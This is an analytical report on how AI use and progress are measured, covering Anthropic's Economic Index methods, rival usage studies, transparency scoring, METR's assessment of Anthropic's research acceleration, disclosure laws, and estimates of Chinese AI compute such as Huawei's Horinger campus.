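Handa and colleagues checked 150 labels of each kind by hand. Reviewers accepted 86% of the matches to individual O*NET tasks and 90.7% of the interaction types. With 150 examples, the 95% interval for the 86% figure is roughly 80% to 92%. The examples came from conversations on which users had sent feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy lets staff read those. These conversations may be easier or harder to classify than ordinary ones.

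If all the errors in labelling interaction types went in the same direction, the true automation share could be anywhere from 34 to 52%. The errors probably cancel out in part, so 43% is a reasonable estimate, but classifier error could easily explain a change of two or three points between editions. Errors that stayed the same between editions would affect the trend less, but a newer model may make different ones.

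Claude also judges its own success. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, data from November 2025 put Claude's success rate at about 60% on business requests that would take a person less than an hour, and 45% on those that would take more than five hours. The rate was 50% at about 3.5 hours, close to METR's 50% time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, a model from the same year. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because Claude also estimated the length of the tasks, and users choose tasks they expect it to manage. In the chat service, where users can correct Claude along the way, the estimated task length for a 50% success rate was about 19 hours.

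### Use per person by country

To compare countries, Anthropic adjusts for population. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* gives the formula for the Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI):

AUI = country's share of Claude use ÷ country's share of the world's working-age population

An index value of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use matches its share of population. In the June 2026 data, which cover 121 countries, Australia had the highest value, at 6.40. Uruguay had 1.89, Brazil 0.96 and Haiti 0.14.

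The AUI is a relative measure, so a country's value falls if its use grows more slowly than the world's, even if its people use Claude more than before. It also covers only Claude, so a country where nearly everyone uses ChatGPT instead would have a low AUI however much its people relied on AI.

### The June 2026 edition

The index has changed its method repeatedly. The table leaves out the edition of March 2025.

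| Edition | Data from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | December 2024 and January 2025 | Free and Pro users of Claude.ai only |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | Added business traffic and figures by country and US state |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | Added success, autonomy, purpose, complexity and skill |
| March 2026 | 5–12 February 2026 | Added comparisons by how long ago users signed up |
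| June 2026 | April and May 2026 | Daily sampling, monthly totals, labels for outputs and a user survey |

The business traffic comes through Anthropic's API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. When Anthropic first included this traffic in the index, API customers were much more likely than consumers to automate tasks. The index covers only traffic that reaches Anthropic directly, so it leaves out businesses that use Claude through another company's cloud. Sales through those clouds also make AI developers' revenues hard to compare.

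For the June edition, Anthropic replaced seven-day samples with a small sample taken every day. In April and May, about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays, compared with just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A seven-day sample always includes one weekend, but it may or may not include a deadline or holiday. The first edition's main sample, for example, ended two days before Christmas.

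The new labels sort conversations by what Claude produced. They cover Claude.ai chats and Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer office tasks. Of these conversations, 17% produced explanations, 15% documents or reports and 11% personal guidance. Code and other technical work made up only about a sixth, partly because programmers have moved to Claude Code, an agent for writing software.

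Anthropic also scored how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kind of task. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. The average autonomy score will therefore rise if more users move to Claude Code, even if nothing changes within any of the products.

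The survey linked about 9,700 users' answers to their Claude sessions. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. But about 30% of respondents had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Respondents' estimates of the share of their tasks that AI can do were also higher than estimates based on Claude's logs. Anthropic says this is because people do not do every task in their occupation and the survey over-represents heavy users. Work done with rival products, which Anthropic cannot see, may also contribute.

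The changes in method make it hard to compare the June figures with earlier ones. If every day had the same number of conversations, the June personal shares of 35% on weekdays and 49% at weekends would average 39%, compared with 42% of Claude.ai conversations in February. The difference could reflect a fall in personal use, the season or the products included.

Comparisons between older editions also need care. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) puts the computer and mathematical share of Claude.ai use at 36% in August 2025, and the share was 35% in February 2026. Yet the March edition reports that the share fell 18% between the two dates, which would have left it at about 30%, so the 18% fall cannot have been calculated from the published shares.

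### How a share can rise without a change in behaviour

The personal share of Claude.ai conversations rose from 35% in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic (2026), in the March edition, attributes these changes to students in some countries being on holiday and more casual users signing up, so the higher personal share need not mean that individuals were using Claude more in their private lives.

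The table shows how these two changes could produce the February figures. It starts with 100 conversations in November, 46 of them for work, assuming the three categories cover all conversations. Students on holiday then have eight fewer coursework conversations, and newcomers add ten conversations, eight of them personal.

| Purpose | November | Students away | Newcomers | Total | New share | Published share, February |
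|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 46 | 0 | +1 | 47 | 46% | 46% |
| Personal | 35 | 0 | +8 | 43 | 42% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19 | −8 | +1 | 12 | 12% | 12% |
| All | 100 | −8 | +10 | 102 | 100% | 100% |

This example reproduces the published shares exactly, although no existing user has more personal conversations than before. The students' absence alone raises the personal share to 38%, because the 35 personal conversations are now out of 92 instead of 100.

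The actual newcomers were probably less casual than those in the example. In February, 44% of the newest users' conversations were personal, compared with 38% for people who had signed up a year earlier. At those rates, newcomers would have to account for two-thirds of all conversations to raise the overall share from 38% to 42%, which is unlikely after three months. Some programmers also moved their work from Claude.ai to Claude Code, which would raise the personal share of the remaining Claude.ai conversations. Even so, some established users may have changed their habits.

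Finding out requires comparing, from month to month, people who signed up at the same time. Anthropic gave the share of personal use by signup date for February, but the comparison also needs those figures for November.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's studies

OpenAI has examined whether changes in ChatGPT use come from users changing their habits or from a changing mix of users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025. Most of the rise came from changes within groups of users who had joined at the same time. The effect of the user mix varies from case to case, and only the developer has the data to measure it.

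Microsoft's best-known study, *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), used conversations with the free version of Bing Copilot. It gave each conversation two sets of labels, one for what the user wanted to do and one for what the AI did. If someone asks how to print a document, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to teach someone to use it. In 40% of conversations, the two sets did not overlap. Anthropic's matching gives each conversation one task, so it cannot separate work that AI does from work that AI helps a person do.

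| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | One million chats and one million API transcripts in early 2026; daily samples since | About 1.1 million conversations, May 2024 to mid-2025 | 200,000 US conversations, January to September 2024 |
| Business traffic | Direct API traffic since September 2025 | None | None |
| Classification | O*NET tasks and five interaction types | Topic, purpose, and whether the user asks, delegates or expresses something | O*NET work activities, for user and AI separately |
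| Public data | Tables for each edition | Charts and classifier instructions | Scores by occupation |

Only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages were about programming, while computer and mathematical tasks made up more than a third of Claude.ai conversations in the same period. The categories are defined differently, but that alone cannot explain such a large gap. Each company's figures describe the people who chose its product, so neither reliably shows how people use AI in general.

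Anthropic's data are the most open of the three. Researchers can download its tables from Hugging Face, including the March 2025 release in Anthropic's *EconomicIndex* (2025) and the monthly files of June 2026. They can recompute totals and compare countries, but they cannot check the labels, because nobody outside Anthropic can read the conversations. Each of the three companies chose the categories, ran the classifier and decided what to publish.

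### The Census Bureau's business survey

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey avoids some of these problems. It samples about 1.2 million firms across the economy and asks them every few weeks about recent AI use, whichever developer's product they use. It also includes firms that use no AI, which never appear in a developer's logs. The survey is less detailed, though, since a yes does not show which tasks a firm uses AI for.

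The Census Bureau changed the survey's AI question in November 2025, so results from before and after are not directly comparable. It used to ask whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function, so a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot clearly counts. The share of firms answering yes rose from roughly 10% to roughly 18% within weeks. Real adoption cannot have grown that fast, so most of the increase must come from the wording.

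A forecaster could join the two series by multiplying the old figures by 1.8. This assumes the wider question would have raised the share by the same factor in 2023, when firms may have used AI for very different things. Fitting separate trends before and after the change is safer, although the newer series covers only about a year.

Even the wider Census question gives a much lower figure than the 88% that the AI Index quotes from McKinsey's survey, which has many respondents from large companies. The Census figure is the better estimate of how many firms use AI, but it counts large and small companies equally, so it understates the share of workers whose employers use AI.

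## Company disclosure and unreleased models

Developers publish usage statistics voluntarily, and trackers also rely on voluntary disclosure for most of what they know about how a model was made. An analyst can estimate a data center's power from the fans on its roof, but can't tell from outside how many parameters a model has or how much text its developer trained it on. When a company keeps those two numbers private, Epoch AI can't apply its preferred formula for training compute.

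### Scoring companies on what they disclose

Since 2023, university researchers, most of them at Stanford and Princeton, have graded AI companies on their openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a general-purpose model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, that developers can adapt to many uses. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources used to build a model, including training data and compute, and the rest cover the model itself and what happens after its release. Written notes define how much a company has to disclose to earn each point. For example, a company earns the point for licensed data by naming its five main sources.

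The team asks each company for a report on its practices, scores the answers, and gives the company a chance to clarify them or disclose more. If a company sends nothing, the team searches public documents instead, as it did for six companies in 2025, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025, but the method differed each year, so the scores are not directly comparable. In 2023 the team used only information that was already public. In 2024 companies could disclose new information in their reports, and they did so on an average of 16.6 indicators, which explains much of the rise. In 2025 the team changed the indicators for the first time and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter requirements for several of them. That year 30%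 of the companies it contacted agreed to send a report, down from 74% in 2024.

The set of companies also changed. The four added in 2025 all scored low: DeepSeek 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The other nine averaged about 49, down six points from about 55 in 2024, while the overall average fell by seventeen. IBM and Writer improved, but Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. The stricter indicators account for an unknown part of these losses.

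Individual facts are better evidence that companies are disclosing less. AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports scores. Trackers that copy those scores therefore can't show how much of an improvement comes from test questions that were in the training data.

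The best-documented models are the least useful for studying the frontier. IBM (which scored 95), Writer and AI21 Labs sell mainly to other businesses, and none makes the models that set capability records. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are in a middle group that averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

### Models that only insiders use

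Even a complete record of released models would lag behind what developers have built. Trackers usually date a model by its release, but its developer may have used it for months by then. The Indian Express lists three Anthropic models that were unreleased when METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had finished training the first in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October.

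A constant delay between a developer's first use of a model and its release shifts the public trend line without changing its slope. If the delay were always four months, the public record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would stay about 4.7 points behind the internal one, at the current pace of 14 points a year. A growing delay flattens the slope. If the delay lengthened from two months to six over a year, the public would see only eight months of progress in those twelve, and a true rate of 14 points a year would look like about 9. If companies started releasing models sooner, the public line would show an acceleration that had not happened.

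A pause in releases can also hide continuing research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra model. Over the following week, OpenAI cut the compute allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59% but raised the allocation for other models by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the cut. This implies that Astra-class models had received about a quarter of OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute and that the total fell by only about 2%. An outsider who saw a delayed release might have concluded that OpenAI's research had slowed.

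Public test scores also do not show how much AI contributes to building its successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that measuring this contribution requires direct evidence from inside AI companies, which outsiders can see only if a company gives them access.

### METR's assessment at Anthropic

METR has had the most extensive access of this kind so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, contributing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews. The data they saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, the volume of code and spending on agents. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to share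 with METR.

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic took the software Epoch AI uses to estimate one score per model and added its own tests. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few results connect the public data to the internal data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable to scores on the public index. The AECI is more useful for comparing Anthropic's models with one another.

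METR compared how fast scores had grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew before that. The table shows how the result depends on the models and methods.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR, adding newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
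| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

In one year, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at its earlier rate. Few outsiders had expected this much. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

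As thezvi notes, the public models' scores alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace. The newer internal models make a one-time jump much less plausible, because their scores keep rising along the steeper line. A one-time jump and a lasting speedup lead to very different forecasts for 2027, and someone with only public data would have had little basis for choosing between them.

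METR offers two explanations for the lower result of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right because they don't have the internal scores.

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, and stresses how uncertain this is. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, AI would account for 0.8 of the added 1.0, and the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant and seldom contributes fully independently. METR also thinks that other causes probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025.

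Surveys of Anthropic's staff add little to this estimate. METR treated the polls behind the twelvefold productivity figure as very weak evidence, because employees answered quickly and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount (summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, asked the company to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it.

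### Spending and other objections

More spending could explain part of the acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, made this case about the jump in scores with Claude Mythos Preview. Leaks described that model as part of a new tier above Anthropic's Opus models, so Anthropic may have trained it with more compute than its earlier trend suggested. If so, progress could slow again once compute returns to the trend.

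Rising spending on compute would produce an acceleration only if compute grew faster than before. If compute had been growing fourfold a year all along, its contribution to the trend should have stayed about the same. Anthropic's total spending on compute did grow faster in 2026, rising from an average of about $4.5 billion a quarter in the first half of the year to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. But this total includes the cost of serving a fast-growing number of customers, and most of the third-quarter spending came too late to train a model that was finished in July.

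METR saw the training compute figures and is confident that they did not grow faster than before. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the objection, although the public cannot check the figures. It does not rule out that more staff or more computing for experiments contributed, and money buys those too. METR lists causes other than AI among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

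Another of those reasons is that the AECI mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on other work may be slower. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. forecastingaifutures adds that Anthropic may optimise its models for its internal benchmarks, which would raise their scores above what Epoch AI's independent tests would give.

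### What Anthropic removed

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic described its cuts to the report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give rivals a roadmap and increase the risks that concern METR.

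METR found no sign that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, computing or data would stop progress over the next twelve months. But its view of these constraints changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important. A forecaster can use the 1.9 figure for the past year with some confidence, but has much less evidence for judging whether the faster pace will last.

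The assessment also allowed a comparison of Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

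The public sentence was compatible with the private estimate, but it left out how close the company thought it was to the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

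### OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own research

OpenAI measures how often its agents succeed at work that its own researchers give them. An AI classifier estimates how long each task would take a person and looks for evidence of whether the agent succeeded. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

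OpenAI's September report, which describes the method, left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If those are mostly open-ended tasks, which are hard for both people and software to judge, the published rates cover the easier part of the work. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report involved at least one human intervention, whereas the November report describes tasks that agents completed on their own, so the two reports may not form a consistent series.

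OpenAI warns that some of the increase may come from a change in what researchers delegate. Agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, so moving 10% of all tasks from code-writing to monitoring would raise the overall rate by 5.4 percentage points even if the agents did not improve. About 43% of all tasks would have to move to explain the whole 23-point rise, and a shift that large is unlikely. Changes in delegation probably explain some of the increase, and better agents most of it.

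OpenAI also keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year in Epoch AI's series since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT. This difference of only 17% is not evidence that OpenAI has accelerated less than Anthropic, because METR compared Anthropic's recent models with the company's own earlier, slower progress. The OpenAI comparison uses a different index and set of models, and its later baseline already includes the faster progress of reasoning models.

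Researchers' accounts of who had the main ideas are less precise than success rates but more relevant to full automation. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that staff credited people with all the core ideas they named for pretraining GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, pretraining researchers said they developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Staff who worked on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea. Such interviews could reveal an important change that success rates would miss, although people may misremember where an idea came from.

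Google's data point the same way as OpenAI's but measure something slightly different. Naam derived 80% horizons of 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, but the gap doesn't establish that OpenAI's agents are better, because he adjusted OpenAI's figure and the two companies' employees delegate different work. He left Anthropic out of most of his analysis because it had not released comparably detailed data. Alphabet, Google's parent company, also reports that AI generates half of Google's new code, but that share does not show how much AI speeds up research.

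These series could be comparable if the companies ran their agents on a shared set of tasks or let the same outside team classify their records. Until then, each is useful mainly for following one company over time, as long as the company does not change its method.

### What the law requires companies to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, but they give this documentation to regulators on request and need not publish it. They must publish a summary of the content used for training. A developer whose model's training compute crosses 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission is supposed to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk. Trackers could use that list to check their estimates, but it would not show how much compute went into each model.

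These duties mainly concern models that companies place on the EU market, so a model that its developer uses only for internal research can fall outside them. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these developers. Companies that signed it scored slightly higher on the Transparency Index, mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies. Signing seems to have made little difference to what companies reveal about training data or compute.

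California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model. Its strictest rules require those with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They may redact trade secrets if they describe what kind of information they removed and why. The law does not require them to publish training compute or benchmark scores.

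The California law covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so trackers cannot obtain them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. None of these laws requires a company to publish measurements of how much AI speeds up its own research, as OpenAI has proposed.

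## Coverage of Chinese and other non-Western models

Trackers learn little from disclosure laws in Europe and California about AI built elsewhere. A Chinese company that trains a model only for its home market need not report it under these laws. Trackers have to rely on tests, company statements and physical evidence, all of which are scarcer for China than for the United States.

### Why trackers test few Chinese models

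As of September 2026, the update log for METR's time horizons lists DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some of Alibaba's Qwen models in June 2025, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. It lists no Chinese models since then, and no models at all from countries other than the United States and China. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the best models' horizons would have grown more than fourfold between November 2025 and September 2026, so these entries don't reliably show how far Chinese models now trail.

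Privacy is part of the reason, because METR keeps most of its tasks secret. All the Chinese models in the log have open weights, meaning that their developers published the parameters and anyone with enough hardware can run them. To test one, METR has to find a hosting company that runs it correctly and reliably and stores none of the data. Developers of closed Chinese models usually host them, so testing one would mean sending its developer the secret tasks. METR also gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, so it has less reason to spend staff time on a model well behind the frontier.

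The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more Chinese models, but has few results for some of them. The interval for the closed model Qwen3-Max, for example, spans about fifteen months of frontier progress.

Language could also put Chinese models at a disadvantage, because GPQA Diamond, MMLU, SWE-bench Verified and most other well-known benchmarks are in English. The effect is probably modest. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese and American developers largely pretrain on the same, mostly Western, internet, and puts Chinese at only about 1.1% of web content. English tests are a worse guide to how well a model serves people who work in Chinese than to how capable it is.

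Late additions change the counts most for countries with few models. When the AI Index updated its count of notable models for 2025, South Korea's total rose by 60%. The Chinese and American totals each rose by less than a fifth, so the update doesn't suggest that Epoch AI adds Chinese models later than American ones.

### Measuring Huawei's data center in Horinger

Most sites in Epoch AI's data center hub are in the United States. Epoch AI has much less evidence of a company's plans where local governments don't publish permits, especially before construction begins. In China, buildings also often hide substations from view.

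The type of chip is also harder to guess, because a Chinese operator may use Huawei chips, legally bought Nvidia chips or smuggled ones. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Nvidia's latest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient as China's. The same number of megawatts could therefore power very different amounts of computing.

Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is an easier case because Huawei makes and owns the chips. For *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) bought high-resolution satellite images of the campus's three zones. The buildings look nearly identical, but those in the North zone have far fewer cooling towers, so the analysts concluded that the North zone buildings probably do not house powerful AI chips. Epoch AI's model gives an estimated combined IT power capacity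 of 286 MW for the four remaining buildings that appear complete, based on their cooling equipment.

Xataka reports two cross-checks, the capacities of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Both are within about 20% of the estimate. If 304 MW is the substation's full rating, however, it also has to cover cooling, which would leave about 250 MW for the computers at Epoch AI's default ratio of 1.2 between total and IT power.

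The analysts judged which buildings were running by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars and coloured "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear because the satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, and the fan blades move in between. For one building, the analysts used a local government notice in place of a permit. The notice announced a "completion acceptance filing" in September 2026, and they allowed three more months for installing the servers.

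The table shows what each building adds, calculated from the running totals in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. The last two rows are forecasts.

| Building | Operating by | Added IT power (MW) | Added H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 | December 2026 | 46 | 23,000 |
| 6 | February 2028 | 135 | 37,000 |

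The first four rows add up to 216 MW rather than 286 MW because Epoch AI assumes only about 76% of the racks hold equipment. That is the reported occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area, including data centers that do not run AI. If Huawei has filled its AI buildings completely, the site has about a third more computing power than Epoch AI estimates.

Cottier and Bye then estimated which chips would fill the racks from Huawei's estimated sales over time, assuming that a chip starts running four months after its sale. The three operating buildings would hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs account for about 80,000 of the published total of 81,000 H100-equivalents. The 90% interval for the total is 36,000 to 141,000.

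Cottier and Bye put this at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That share implies an Epoch AI capacity figure of about 1.15 million H100-equivalents, but a day before the full study came out, Epoch AI's dashboard gave 1.5 million, which would make the share about 5%. Even the top of Horinger's interval is only an eighth of the lower capacity figure, so the gap is large whichever figure is used.

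The gap looks much smaller when measured by power. Horinger's 170 MW is 14% of the 1,246 MW that Epoch AI listed for Colossus 2 at the end of November.

The forecast for Building 6 is the least certain in the table. It assumes Ascend 950DT chips and gives Building 6 almost three times the power of Building 2, but only 1.6 times the computing capacity. Either an assumption is wrong, or peak 8-bit speed is a poor measure of what the new chips can do. Epoch AI also estimates Horinger's cost at $6.4 billion using its usual figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, although Huawei's chips may not cost the same per watt as Nvidia's.

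### Domestic, smuggled and rented chips

Estimates of Huawei's chip production relative to Nvidia's agree fairly well. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives 5% for 2025 and 4% for 2026, even with generous assumptions about Huawei's factories. The council was arguing for keeping US export controls, but Epoch AI's shipment estimates for late 2025 give a similar figure of 4.5%.

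Some of those chips did not come from Chinese factories. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Together they are equivalent to about a million H100s. A 910B contains one die and a 910C two, so the 600,000 910Bs and 907,000 910Cs that Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold by March 2026 needed about 2.4 million dies, all of which TSMC could have supplied. Huawei's past sales are therefore weak evidence of how many chips China can make by itself.

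Huawei's future chip output depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. Huawei would therefore remain far behind Nvidia unless the smuggling estimate were wrong by a very large margin.

It is much harder to estimate how much computing Chinese companies use in total:

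China's computing = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic chips + chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added these up and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate team estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and got nearly the same number. The agreement is more reassuring because both teams finished before comparing results. But ChinaTalk is confident only that its figure is within a factor of ten, and two estimates that rough can match by chance.

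*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official national total of 788 exaFLOPS at 16-bit precision for June 2025, or 788 × 10^18 operations a second. An H100 does about 10^15, so the total equals roughly 800,000 H100s. This figure does not settle the question because it is older than ChinaTalk's estimate, and official statistics are unlikely to include smuggled chips or servers in other countries.

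The largest unknown is how many chips Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents remotely. The range is wide because cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, gives about 1 million for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A map of data centers counts these chips in the country where they are located, and an ownership table assigns them to the cloud provider, so neither shows that a Chinese company is using them.

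Knowing the size of a cluster may not be enough to estimate a model's training compute. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. Epoch AI's hardware formula for training compute would need the utilization of those chips as well as their number.

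### Private investment and state money

The AI Index reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures leave out the state-backed funds through which Chinese governments invest in technology companies.

The omission affects the ratio far more than the ranking. Another $16 billion from state funds in 2025 would have brought the ratio down to 10 to 1, but closing the gap would have taken more than $270 billion.

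Public money also pays for infrastructure, almost none of which would appear in a tracker of venture capital. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, describes the state project "East Data, West Computing", which aimed to raise China's national computing capacity to 300 exaFLOPS at 32-bit precision in 2025. Hanso counts 633 large data centers in China in 2023, alongside 60 "intelligent computing" centers.

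The Index's private investment figures also omit what companies spend from their own funds. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's Horinger campus alone has cost about half as much as all the Chinese private investment the Index recorded for 2025. But the American total also excludes the data centers Amazon, Google and Microsoft build for themselves, so adding company spending for both countries would probably widen the American lead in dollars.

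Research staff also cost less in China. Qian estimates that pay at leading Chinese AI companies is roughly an eighth of the American level, so the investment gap overstates the difference in the number of researchers. The gap is a better guide to how much advanced hardware companies can buy, although export controls limit Chinese purchases regardless of budget.

### How many months behind?

Analysts often express the gap between two countries' models as a lag, meaning how long ago the leading country's models were as capable as the other country's are now. The growth rates in this table are 14 points a year, from Epoch AI's index, and a doubling every 131 days, from METR.

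| Lag | Gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Tasks the leader can finish are longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 7 points | 2.6 |
| 9 months | 10.5 points | 4.3 |

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects several recent estimates. In September 2026 Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were three to six months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months between GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies stop Chinese ones from distilling their models, which means training new models on their answers. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress comes from distillation.

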